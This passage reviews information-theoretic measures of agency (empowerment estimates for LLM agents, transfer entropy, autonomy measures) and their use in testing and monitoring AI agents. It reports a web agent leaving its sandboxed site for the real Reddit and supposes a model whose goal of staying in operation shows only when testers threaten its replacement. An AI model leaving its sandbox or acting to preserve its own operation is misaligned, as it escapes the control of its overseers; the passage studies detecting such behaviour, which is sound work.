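The score with the action is higher than the score without it if knowing the action makes it easier to pick out the state that actually followed. In the ideal case, the score with the action is log [p(s* | s, a) / p(s*)] and the score without it is log [p(s* | s) / p(s*)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels p(s*), which nobody could compute for web pages, and leaves log [p(s* | s, a) / p(s* | s)], the logarithm in the definition.

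The training objective in step 4 is called InfoNCE and comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. With K candidates it is

InfoNCE = average of log [e^(score of the true sequel) / mean of e^(score) over all K candidates].

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the InfoNCE bound never exceeds the mutual information between the present and what follows. It also never exceeds log₂ K bits, since picking one item out of K can convey at most that much information. EELMA uses batches of 256, so its ceiling is 8 bits. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the bound falls short of the true value well before it reaches the ceiling. When the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at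 most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

The 8-bit ceiling may be too low even though EELMA's average scores on web and customer-service tasks are all below 1 bit, because it limits the total information that the state and action together provide about the sequel. On a large website, the current page alone may be enough to pick out the true sequel from 256 candidates, and training then does little to make the encoders use the action.

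EELMA's final score is a difference between raw matching scores, not between InfoNCE values, so the ceiling does not strictly bind it, but using raw scores creates another difficulty. Ryu and colleagues prove that InfoNCE training determines the ratio only up to an unknown factor, which can differ for every item on the given side of the multiple-choice task, and that adding candidates does not remove this factor. In EELMA's published objective, the given side is the present state and action, so the score may be too high for some actions and too low for others. Myers and colleagues trained in both directions, matching presents to sequels as well as sequels to presents, which reduces the unknown factor to a single constant. They point out that this constant does not matter when training an assistant to raise the score. A detector, however, has to compare the score with a threshold, so the constant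 matters there. Ryu and colleagues suggest including cases where none of the candidates is the true sequel. This determines the scale and greatly reduces the error in their experiments, though nobody seems to have added it to EELMA.

Mutual information is never negative, but EELMA sometimes gives negative estimates of it. Song and colleagues attribute these to small samples and approximation error, and consider the relative values still useful where the estimator has been shown to track the true values. They call the estimate a lower bound, but it is not guaranteed to be one, because the difference between two underestimates can be too high or too low.

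### From influence to reward

Song and colleagues expect effective empowerment to track capability because of a theorem by Myers and colleagues. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where E is the effective empowerment summed over time with later steps discounted, J is the agent's average reward over many possible goals, and e is Euler's number. The theorem assumes that the agent favours actions with higher expected reward, with β measuring how strongly, and that it can eventually reach every state. It also assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed, meaning that every way of spreading reward over the states is equally likely to be the agent's goal.

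The theorem implies that J cannot be very low if E is high, but an agent with little effective empowerment may still earn a great deal of reward. For example, the fixed-goal seeker earns the maximum reward for standing in cell 3. In Song and colleagues' version, J also includes a bonus for unpredictable actions, so it is not purely a measure of success.

The least realistic assumption is the uniform distribution, under which an error page is as likely to be desirable as a completed purchase. Real tasks reward a very small and unusual set of states, and whether influence over states in general correlates with success at those tasks is an empirical question.

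### Agreement with direct counts in two games

Song and colleagues began with games small enough for direct counting. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a goal square on a five-by-five grid with four boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks on three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Both models read and wrote ordinary text, and the researchers collected 800 runs.

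The scores followed a sensible pattern. They were lowest for an agent confined to two squares by immovable boxes, higher for one with an open route, and highest for one that could push the boxes. Legal moves scored significantly higher than illegal ones, which change nothing. The typical error per state was 0.056 bits in Gridworld, where the average score by direct count was 0.134 bits, and 0.158 bits in Tower of Hanoi, where the average was 0.295 bits. The error in Tower of Hanoi was therefore more than half the average score. Because the direct counts come from the agents' own runs, the comparison tests how well the networks approximate effective empowerment, but not whether effective empowerment is worth approximating.

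The experimenters then had a small language model rephrase every observation. Direct counting failed because the same position appeared under many descriptions. EELMA's typical error was small in both games, at 0.048 and 0.127 bits. The paper's appendix shows, however, that EELMA's average score for Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025 after the rephrasing. Song and colleagues acknowledge there that the method handles varied wording only partially.

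The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the embedding model. On the rephrased Gridworld, the typical error was 0.107 bits with the embedding model unchanged and 0.056 bits after light fine-tuning, while heavier fine-tuning made training collapse. The smallest of three embedding models gave the lowest error, 0.034 bits. Two laboratories that chose or tuned their embedding models differently could therefore get noticeably different scores from the same runs.

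As an alternative requiring less computation, Song and colleagues gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the definition of empowerment and statistics on each state and asked for a score. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. This error is less serious than it sounds because the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, while the true values were fractions of a bit.

In larger samples from both games, the score rose and fell with performance when the experimenters altered the agent. Removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting had the clearest effect, lowering effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families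 did not show this trend. Adding boxes or disks lowered the reward and also lowered the score relative to the maximum that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives. The experimenters drew a new goal for each run, which is also the condition under which the corridor's seeker scores well.

### Web browsing

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, such as finding the price range of a printer in an online shop. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. The two were closely correlated on three sites (0.83 to 0.94) but unrelated on the fourth, Shopping. The table gives the success rate and effective empowerment of the three OpenAI models.

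| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shopping Admin | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

GPT-4o has the highest effective empowerment in all four domains, yet o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o in three of them. On Reddit, o3 succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-4o-mini but had lower effective empowerment. The good correlations depend on discounting, which penalises o3 for taking more steps. Discounting is a defensible way to measure efficiency, but a safety tester would usually care more about whether a model can do something than about how many steps it takes.

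Song and colleagues suggest that Shopping is hard because it requires reasoning about prices, so navigating the site more effectively does not help. This is plausible, and it means the score can miss a kind of capability.

The estimate failed in a different way on Reddit, where Qwen2.5-32B did poorly at the tasks but scored about as high for empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the copy of the site for outside addresses, mostly the real Reddit, but also blank pages and Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, though they also attribute it to confusion between the copy and the original. Visiting many varied pages raised the agent's score without advancing the task. Flagging these runs would therefore be a false alarm in a test for goal-directedness, though it would be correct in a monitor for agents that leave their sandbox.

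### Customer service and the pooled results

The second benchmark, τ-bench, has agents serve simulated customers by calling software tools. Song and colleagues ran the 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on it. In the airline domain, the scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did discounted reward. In the retail domain, the order of the scores reversed. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, and each call returned its own error message. Because the action determined which message came back, the information between actions and later states was in fact high, but it was unrelated to serving the customer.

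Song and colleagues attribute the contrast to performance. The models passed 28–34% of the airline tasks but only 3–7% of the retail tasks, and they argue that varied output dominates the score when every model fails almost every task. But according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks, because many tasks are requests the agent should refuse and the grading mainly checks that the database has not changed. All three Qwen models did worse than this agent on the airline tasks. So did o3, which passed 20% of the same 50 tasks in a different set-up, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%. The airline result is the main evidence that EELMA tracks capability in tool use, but it relies on pass rates that are a doubtful measure of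 capability.

Song and colleagues also compared EELMA with simpler statistics that measure only how varied an agent's behaviour is. The table shows how well the ranking by each measure matches the ranking by discounted reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, with all models and domains pooled.

| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
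| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Ratio of unique states | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA has the highest correlation with performance on both benchmarks, and entropy's negative correlations on τ-bench illustrate why variety alone is a poor sign of skill. But neither of EELMA's correlations, 0.39 from 16 points and 0.71 from 6, would be significant at the usual 5% level. A measure could also reach 0.71 without ranking the models correctly. One that put every airline result above every retail result, but ranked the retail models in exactly the reverse order, would have a pooled correlation of 0.77. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* claims in its lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance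 across web browsing and customer service, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Correlations were above 0.8 within three of the WebArena domains but fell to 0.39 across all four. Some sites give every agent a higher score than other sites do, so a score of 0.5 bits means little by itself. A tester would need a separate baseline for each environment, and a new one whenever the environment changed.

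### Logging in

In the experiment closest to detection, Song and colleagues altered the Shopping Admin site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and log in before starting their task. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed to log in in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

Song and colleagues then scored individual actions. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094 bits, a highly significant difference. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112 bits, also a significant difference. Valid usernames scored 0.204 bits more than invalid ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.32). The records contained only 22 invalid usernames, compared with 458 valid ones. The researchers add that a valid username doesn't give access until the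 correct password is entered.

The scores of single actions fit that explanation badly. Valid usernames averaged 0.448 bits and valid passwords only 0.210, although entering the password is what grants access. Even invalid usernames, at 0.170 bits, scored close to valid passwords. The headline comparison between valid and invalid entries also overstates the method's performance, because usernames score higher than passwords in general. About two thirds of the valid entries were usernames, but over nine tenths of the invalid entries were passwords, so part of the gap reflects the type of entry rather than whether it was correct.

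The definition of these scores creates a deeper problem with reading them as gains in power. An action's score is the extent to which the futures that follow it differ from those the agent usually reaches from the same state. Rare actions with distinctive results therefore score high. When the varying-goal seeker starts in cell 3, moving left scores 1.32 bits and staying put scores 2.32, because the seeker stays put half as often. An agent that logged in successfully every time would score 0 for doing so, but a failed login that left the agent locked out would also have a distinctive future and should score above 0. Invalid passwords averaged below 0 over 265 attempts, which suggests that the unknown factor in EELMA's matching scores affects some actions more than others.

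The agents' assigned task required the login, and WebArena's standard instructions include the location of the credentials, so the agents were not grabbing power on their own initiative either. Still, the result shows that EELMA's scores can mark an important moment in a run that nobody labelled beforehand. To use the scores in a monitor, one would need to know how often ordinary clicks score as high as a successful login, which a comparison of averages does not show.

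### Which influence counts, and for which models

An obvious way to reduce false alarms from invented tool calls and outside websites is to count only influence over things that matter. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, with agents that learn to play games. They warn that an agent can otherwise obtain high empowerment by disturbing meaningless variables under its control. In Crafter, a game of gathering resources and building, they counted only the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because otherwise an agent's ability to make itself ill would have counted as power. For a customer-service agent, one could count changes to the database and ignore error messages. However, each such choice requires a judgement about which outcomes are worth pursuing, and empowerment was attractive as a measure because it didn't require such judgements.

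Ji and colleagues cite EELMA but do not rerun it, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Song and colleagues tested only language models from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them failed more than four in five WebArena tasks. Weak agents that get stuck in loops rightly score low, because their actions lead nowhere new. Agents that nearly always find the one efficient route may also score low, for the same reason as the fixed-goal seeker. If so, effective empowerment would rise and then fall as models improve, and a low score could come from either a weak agent or a very capable one.

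## Transfer entropy and directed influence

Effective empowerment covers half of the loop between an agent and its world, the half that runs from actions to later states. Transfer entropy works in both directions, and for any two processes that someone has recorded over time. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed it in 2000 to correct a weakness of mutual information, which can be high between two processes merely because they have a common history. Transfer entropy counts only what the source adds to the target's own past:

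T(Y→X) = average of log₂ [p(xₜ₊₁ | last k values of x, last l values of y) / p(xₜ₊₁ | last k values of x)].

Transfer entropy from Y to X is the conditional mutual information between the next value of X and the recent values of Y, given the recent values of X. The investigator chooses the history lengths, k for X and l for Y, and Schreiber usually prefers l = 1 because it is easier to compute.

One of Schreiber's tests used a row of chaotic units in which each unit influenced only the next one. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring units then had 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy between them was 0 because each unit's own past already predicted its next value.

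### Granger causality

Economists had long used a similar idea, which Clive Granger formalised in 1969. Y "Granger-causes" X if adding Y's past to X's own past improves predictions of X. In practice, one fits two linear regressions, with and without Y's past, and compares their error variances: F = ln(variance without Y / variance with Y).

*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that F = 2T for jointly Gaussian variables, where F is Granger causality and T is transfer entropy in nats. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Transfer entropy is a difference between two entropies, so the constants cancel and leave half the logarithm of the variance ratio, which is F/2.

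The equivalence between transfer entropy and Granger causality is useful because Granger causality has well-understood significance tests, whereas simple estimates of transfer entropy, which sort the data into bins, often fail to converge on the right value. Despite Granger causality's name, neither measure is causal. Barnett and colleagues say that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously.

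### Both directions in the corridor

With k and l set to 1, the transfer entropy from the agent's actions to its cell is I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ), which equals Song and colleagues' one-step effective empowerment. Beyond one step the measures differ, because effective empowerment covers more of the future while transfer entropy includes more of the past.

The table gives this outward transfer, from actions to cells, and the inward transfer, from cells to actions. The agent senses before it acts, so the inward figure measures how much its latest reading helps predict its next action beyond what its past actions already predict. The one-step figures are long-run averages per step, when the seekers are at their goals. The full-history figures are totals for a whole episode.

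| Transfer entropy in bits | Outward, one-step history | Inward, one-step history | Outward, full history | Inward, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 for every step | 0 |
| Script player | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-goal seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Varying-goal seeker | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0.68 |

With a one-step history, the script player looks like the only controller that both affects its surroundings and responds to them. The inward transfer is one bit because, after a move to the right, the player may go right again or turn back, and its cell shows which. Its last two actions also show this, so the inward transfer falls to 0 when the history includes both. It is also 0 if the investigator records the clock itself, since each tick determines the next.

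The inward bit was spurious, because the cell never influences what the script player does. The outward half bit was real, because the player's actions do move the cell. A longer history removes the spurious bit, but it also hides the real effect by making the moves predictable.

Over a whole episode, the fixed-goal seeker's inward transfer is 2.32 bits, because its moves reveal which of the five cells it started in. Its outward transfer is 0, as is its effective empowerment. The varying-goal seeker's outward transfer is 2.32 bits, the full uncertainty about its goal. Its inward transfer is 0.68 bits, or 2.32 if the stored goal counts as part of the controller's past. The random walker's outward transfer exceeds the varying-goal seeker's total by the second step, then grows by 1.32 bits with each further step.

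The full-history totals in the two directions add up to the mutual information between the complete records of actions and cells, which is 3.00 bits for the varying-goal seeker. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) uses a similar identity to study movement guided by a sensed signal, and derives a relationship between transfer entropy and navigational performance. Full-history totals are generally infeasible to estimate from data, so the paper uses one-step values and treats them as upper bounds. These bounds can be loose, as with the script player's inward bit.

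### Why prediction is not causal effect

An agent that closes the shutters whenever the forecast warns of a storm would have a positive transfer entropy to the weather, because its actions predict storms better than past weather does. But atmospheric conditions missing from the records drive both the forecast and the storm. Schreiber's example of a sleeping patient with apnoea has the same problem. More information passed from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but Schreiber concedes that both could have been responding to a common external trigger.

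The usual remedy is to condition on the other possible causes. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that, in branching networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning infers many links that do not exist. In their row of two-state cells, Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on the other neighbour and on only the latest state of the cell itself, and got 0.521 bits, very close to the causal effect of 0.523 bits. Using the cell's last sixteen states instead gave 0.193 bits. They advise including only those past states that are themselves causes when estimating causal effect, and as many past states as possible when measuring predictive transfer. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would rarely know which past states are causes.

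Conditioning also has a cost. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared Granger causality with how strongly a target responds to a typical fluctuation in its source. For a linear system with one source and one target, they found that

Granger causality = response × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between source and target. If the response has three times the variance of the noise, transfer entropy is 1 bit when ρ is 0 but only 0.33 bits when ρ is 0.9. In brain scans of ten people, Granger causality between regions was 39% below the response on average, and 73% below it after conditioning on all the other regions too. The conditioning that removes false links therefore also removes more of the real influence.

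This matters for agents because good control makes actions depend closely on the situation. Suppose that after each move, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a gust shifts the fixed-goal seeker one cell left or right, and the seeker steps back each time. Its inward transfer is then 0.57 bits per step, but its outward transfer is still 0, even though only its actions keep it near cell 3.

### Influence that exists only jointly

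*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) argues that transfer entropy can be wrong about where information comes from even when the records are complete. In one example, X is a series of fair coin flips, and each new value of Y is the exclusive-or of the previous values of X and Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which suggests that a bit passes from X to Y at every step. But X's past alone gives no information about Y's next value, and neither does Y's past alone, although the two together determine it.

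In their other example, X and Y are both coin flips and a third series, Z, is the exclusive-or of their previous values. The transfer entropy to Z from either source is 0, although together X and Y determine Z completely. Conditioning on the other source raises each figure to 1 bit. James and colleagues conclude that conditioning on a variable both subtracts its influence and adds whatever the two sources convey only jointly. Partial information decomposition is an attempt to separate these components.

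Pursuing a goal is an influence of this kind. A seeker in a two-cell corridor, with its goal and starting cell drawn at random, moves if it is not at its goal and stays if it is. Whether it moves is the exclusive-or of its cell and its goal. An observer who knows only the cell or only the goal learns nothing about the seeker's next action. The five-cell corridor has a weaker version of the same effect, which is why knowing the goal raised the varying-goal seeker's score from 0.38 to 1.14 bits.

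### Information flow by intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replace the observed probabilities with the results of interventions. Their information flow from X to Y, with other variables Z held at chosen values, is

I(X→Y | do(z)) = average of log₂ [p(y | do(x), do(z)) / Σ p(x′ | do(z)) p(y | do(x′), do(z))],

where the sum runs over all settings x′ of the source. They compare tracing information to putting dye in a river, because the experimenter introduces variation that the system could not have produced by itself.

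Their clearest example has two units that always hold opposite values, 0 and 1, and swap them at every step. In one version each unit copies the other's value, and in another each unit flips its own value regardless of the other's. Both versions produce identical records, and the transfer entropy is 0 in both. The information flow between the units is 1 bit in the first version and 0 in the second.

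Intervention does not remove the problem of joint influence, as James and colleagues suspected. If an experimenter moves the two-cell seeker to a random cell without knowing its goal, the cell still gives no information about the seeker's action. The information flow from cell to action rises to 1 bit only if the experimenter also holds the goal fixed.

### A goal already reached

Once a seeker in the windless corridor reaches its goal, its cell and action never change again. Both then have zero entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so every measure computed from observing them is 0. A broken machine left in cell 3 would produce the same records. If an experimenter moved the seeker and the machine to random cells, the mutual information between cell and action would be 1.52 bits for the fixed-goal seeker and 0 for the machine.

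Even information flow can be 0 here, because Ay and Polani weight each setting of the source by how often the system itself produces it, and a resting seeker produces only cell 3. The result is 1.52 bits only because the experimenter tries all five cells equally often.

A trained model could be in the same position if its circumstances already satisfied its goal. For example, a model with the goal of staying in operation might do nothing unusual while nobody tried to replace it. To displace such a model, testers would have to threaten its operation, which they would only think to do if they already had some idea of the goal. The corridor has only one thing to displace, the agent's position, but a language model agent's surroundings have many features that might matter to it.

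### Coordination among language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, mostly to study conversation and teamwork. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each player proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to adjust by different amounts.

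Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, another gave each player a persona with a name, occupation and personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other players might do. Three tests looked for information that the players carried jointly:

- The pair test measures what two players' current guesses jointly predict about their next guesses that neither guess predicts alone.
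- The group test takes how well the group's error predicts its own next value, and subtracts the sum of what the individual guesses predict about it.
- The trio test measures how well three players' guesses predict the group's next error, and how much they add to the best pair among them.

Riedl compared the scores with shuffled data, in which guesses were swapped between players or shifted in time. Such baselines are essential because small samples inflate estimates of information. However, *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its title that shuffling fails when behaviour changes over time, as players' behaviour does in a game where they adapt to feedback.

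The pair test detected joint information in all three conditions. In the group test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but pooling the p-values of all groups gave a highly significant result. The bias-corrected group scores were also above zero in every condition, though the evidence was weak for the condition with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.02).

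The trio test separated the conditions most clearly. Three players' guesses predicted the group's next error only when the players had both personas and the instruction to think about others. The best pair's guesses already contained most of this information, which suggests that the players had aligned with one another rather than formed more complex combinations.

However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Joint information predicted success only in combination with overlapping information. Three other large models gave results similar to GPT-4.1's, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating.

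Riedl points out that joint information also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. The group and trio tests use the group's error, which is the difference between its total and the target. Computing them therefore requires knowing the group's goal, so the study is not a search for unknown goals.

### Semantic transfer entropy

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, adapt transfer entropy to measure one speaker's influence on another in a conversation. They use a language model to supply the probabilities.

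1. Give the model the conversation and record the log-likelihood of the target speaker's next message, which is high if the model finds the message predictable.
2. Repeat this with a mask that prevents the model from attending to the source speaker's earlier messages while it predicts the target's message. The rest of the conversation stays in place.
3. Subtract the second log-likelihood from the first and average over messages. The result, in bits per token, is the semantic transfer entropy.

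The measure was validated on three kinds of dialogue. In 3,000 artificial conversations between speakers with a flexible or a rigid style of thinking, flexible speakers had slightly more influence (0.52 compared with 0.46). In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the transfer averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. In 133 sessions of a client-centred therapy, the transfer from therapist to client was 1.62 in poor sessions and 0.76 in good ones, as expected if good therapists follow the client's lead. The main effects held with three language models as the estimator.

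The persuasion result shows that the measure can identify who is leading a conversation, which would be useful for monitoring a chatbot that steers its users. But it does not show that the persuader's goal produced the difference. Questions make their answers easier to predict, so a fixed questionnaire could also score highly. Personal stories and appeals to credibility were associated with lower scores. The donation data were too sparse to show whether influence measured in bits corresponds to influence on behavior.

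The mask changes the estimating model's input but not what the listener heard, so this is still a measure of prediction. Goodall and colleagues accept that a causal interpretation requires, among other things, that no unobserved factor, such as the topic, influences both speakers. If the target is a language model agent, testers could test for causal influence more directly by rerunning the conversation with a different message from the source and comparing the replies.

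### Agency gain

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, measures outward influence from the agent's own side. A small neural network with 192 internal dimensions predicts a four-channel signal, and its actions alter one of the channels. One predictor receives the network's internal state and its action, while another receives only the state. Agency gain is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the prediction error:

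agency gain = error without the action − error with the action.

Ye presents this as an approximation to I(Oₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Hₜ), where O is the observation and H the internal state. This is a one-step transfer entropy with the network's memory in place of the target's past. By Barnett and colleagues' Gaussian result, however, the logarithm of the ratio of the errors gives the information in bits, while the difference between the errors grows with the scale of the signal.

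To check that the predictor depends on the action, Ye replaces its action input with zero while the real action continues to affect the signal. The prediction error rises by a factor that Ye calls the spike. After training in the main run, knowing the action removed 81% of the error, and the spike was 17.

During an earlier phase, when actions were random, knowing the action removed 99% of the prediction error, more than it did after training. Similarly, the corridor's random walker has the highest one-step outward transfer. When Ye trained the policy directly to increase agency gain, it settled on a nearly constant action. The gain then vanished because the predictor without access to the action could learn the constant. Ye concludes that agency gain measures how much actions vary rather than whether they exist, which is also why outward transfer is 0 for the fixed-goal seeker.

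In one of the runs with a constant action, the spike averaged 141. The predictor had come to rely on the constant, and a zero disrupted its predictions. This was a real intervention, but on the predictor's input rather than on the world, so a large spike shows only that the predictor relies on the action input. The policy that did well also had an advantage because at each step it tried out four candidate actions and took the one for which the two predictors' outputs differed most, which is close to selecting for agency gain itself.

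### What directed influence leaves open about goals

High transfer entropy from a system to its surroundings means that the system's actions help predict what happens next in the surroundings, beyond what the surroundings' own past predicts. A changing goal could produce this, but so could a random number generator or a script longer than the history the observer uses. Low outward transfer doesn't rule out an agent, because an agent pursuing a single goal in a predictable world also produces it.

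High inward transfer is somewhat better evidence, because an agent has to respond to its surroundings to keep pursuing a goal when conditions change. But a language model agent that obeyed every instruction it found on a web page would also have high inward transfer, even though its behaviour would reflect other people's goals. An agent with a firm goal might ignore most of what it read and respond strongly to a few relevant facts. Testers could look for this selectivity by changing one fact at a time, such as whether a successor model is about to replace the agent, and measuring the effect on its actions. An effect would show that the fact influences the agent's behaviour, but not why.

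Displacing the system is more informative when the experimenter also records where it ends up. The fixed-goal seeker reaches cell 3 within two steps from any starting cell, whereas the script player paces between cells that depend on where it starts. The random walker's position also eventually stops depending on its starting point, but it could then be anywhere. Reliably reaching one outcome from different starting points is a sign of goal-directedness that neither direction of transfer entropy captures alone. It is not proof, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the same place without sensing anything or choosing an action.

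## Autonomy measured as self-determination

Inward transfer entropy measures how much an agent's surroundings add to a prediction that already uses the agent's own past. Measures of self-determination instead quantify how much the agent's own state contributes. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed two such measures in *Autonomy*. They called the proposal tentative and remarked that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare, given that many disciplines treat the concept as basic.

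Let X be the system's internal state, such as the contents of its memory, and E the state of its environment. The two measures are

A* = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ)

A_m = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ).

A* is the information that the system's present state carries about its next state. A_m is the same quantity conditioned on the environment's present state and the m states before it.

The condition matters, for example, when a thermometer's reading always equals the air temperature one minute earlier. The weather changes slowly, so each reading predicts the next one well and A* is high. But the present air temperature determines the next reading, so A_0 is 0. This is the right answer because the thermometer's current reading has no effect on its next one.

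Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A_m for systems that cannot influence their environment. They recommend A* for systems that fully control their environment, because the environment then carries copies of the system's own state, and conditioning on those copies, as A_m does, removes the system's contribution. Most agents both respond to their surroundings and alter them, so the records do not show whether the agent or the environment caused a correlation.

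### Informational closure

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use both measures to look for the boundaries of living individuals. They start from the total information that system and environment together carry about the system's next state. One can credit the system first and give the environment only what it adds, or credit the environment first. The total is the same either way, so

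A* + I(Xₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Xₜ) = A_0 + I(Xₜ₊₁; Eₜ).

The conditional term on the left is the information flow from the environment into the system, a one-step transfer entropy. When it is 0, the system is informationally closed. A stopwatch running in a drawer is trivially closed because it is independent of its surroundings. A tide clock, which turns at the pace of the tides, is also closed. Its position matches the sea, but someone who can see the clock learns nothing more about its next position by looking at the sea. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, call closure non-trivial when the system also contains information about its environment.

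Rearranging the identity gives a measure of non-trivial informational closure:

NTIC = A* − A_0 = I(Xₜ₊₁; Eₜ) − information flow.

Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) is high when the environment predicts the system's next state but adds little to what the system's present state already predicts. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, consider the idea that NTIC captures modelling in an abstract sense, regardless of the system's internal structure or whether it contains explicit representations. This would be useful for studying neural networks, whose representations are hard to find.

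However, the thermometer also has a high NTIC, although it only follows the weather with a delay. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, found the same pattern in a simulation of two binary units. When the environment unit tended to keep its value and strongly influenced the system unit, A* was high while A_0 and the information flow were low. They interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised the flow, but a thermometer fits that description equally well. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, adds that a high NTIC does not guarantee a low information flow.

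NTIC is negative when system and environment jointly determine the next state. Suppose a button toggles a lamp between on and off, and someone presses it at random in half the time steps. Neither the lamp's state nor the button press alone predicts whether the lamp will be on next, as in the exclusive-or examples of transfer entropy. A* is therefore 0, A_0 is 1 bit and NTIC is −1 bit.

Researchers disagree about which value of NTIC indicates autonomy. *Community First Theory* (2026), which concerns cells in a collective, argues that zero information flow is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy, since isolation alone also produces it. It looks for an NTIC near 0 in a cell whose surroundings still carry information about its future. It interprets a high NTIC with zero flow, as the tide clock has, as a sign that the collective dominates the cell.

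### Why a clock outranks a goal-seeker

In the corridor, the environment is the agent's cell, and the internal state is the script player's clock or the varying-goal seeker's stored goal. The other two controllers have no memory, so their internal state never changes.

| Controller | A* | A_0 (present cell known) | A_1 (previous cell also known) | NTIC (present cell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
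| Script player | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fixed-goal seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying-goal seeker, at its goal | 2.32 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |

Each of the clock's four phases determines the next, so A* is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The present cell identifies the phase unless it is cell 2, which the player occupies in two of the four phases, so A_0 is half a bit. The present and previous cells together always identify the phase, so A_1 is 0.

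A* is the recommended measure here because the clock drives the agent's position, and it scores a clock 2 bits higher than a goal-seeker. Storing the goal in memory would not raise the fixed-goal seeker's score, because a state that never changes has no entropy. The clock's high score is correct, since a clock does determine its own states. A short report on the work, Bertschinger's *Autonomy* (2009), notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the corridor example shows that a system needs little besides memory to score high on A*.

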